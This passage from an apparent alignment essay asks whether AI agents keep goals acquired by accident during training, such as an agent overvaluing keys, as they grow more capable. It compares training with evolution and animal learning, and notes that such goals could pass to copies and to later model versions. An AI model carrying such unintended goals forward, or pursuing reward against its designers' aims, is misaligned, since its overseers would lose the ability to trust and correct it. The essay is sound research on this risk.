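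The essay's view would change if, for example, a series of increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changed greatly. Existing experiments on keys and coins can't test this, because the agents' understanding didn't develop after training. Researchers could start with an agent that overvalues keys, train it in much richer games where keys are rare and useless, and then check whether it still goes out of its way for them.

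### Where the comparison with animals fails

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and that learning within an animal's lifetime is a closer one. What an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits in the next generation. Policy-gradient training, by contrast, adjusts a network directly in response to what it has just done. Evolution had no way to strengthen a particular thought about genetic fitness, so people's lack of interest in fitness is weak evidence about whether models will pursue reward.

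Unlike animals, AI systems can also be copied. A macaque's liking for stones ends when it dies, and younger monkeys have to acquire their own. A model's tendencies are in its weights, so every copy has them, and the next stage of training can start from them. Gwern sees copying as a way for robots to avoid practising, but a copy of an expert robot would also have any goals the original had acquired while practising.

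In animals, how a behaviour evolved and how an individual came to want it are separate questions. For a model whose weights pass from one version to the next, the two questions can have the same answer, because later versions may start with a habit that an earlier one acquired by accident.

Language models also share no biological ancestor with dolphins or octopuses, so a playful model might seem to show that play arises wherever there is enough intelligence. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) explain in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* that such a claim requires the trait to have arisen independently in each case. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, which suggests that moving fast through water favours that shape. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the number of hoofed species is much weaker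 evidence of what hooves are good for.

The language model Eko inherited games such as basketball from human writing, so its play did not arise independently of human play. The curious agent that Haber and colleagues built is a more independent case because it played with objects without being trained on any text, although its designers had supplied the motive.
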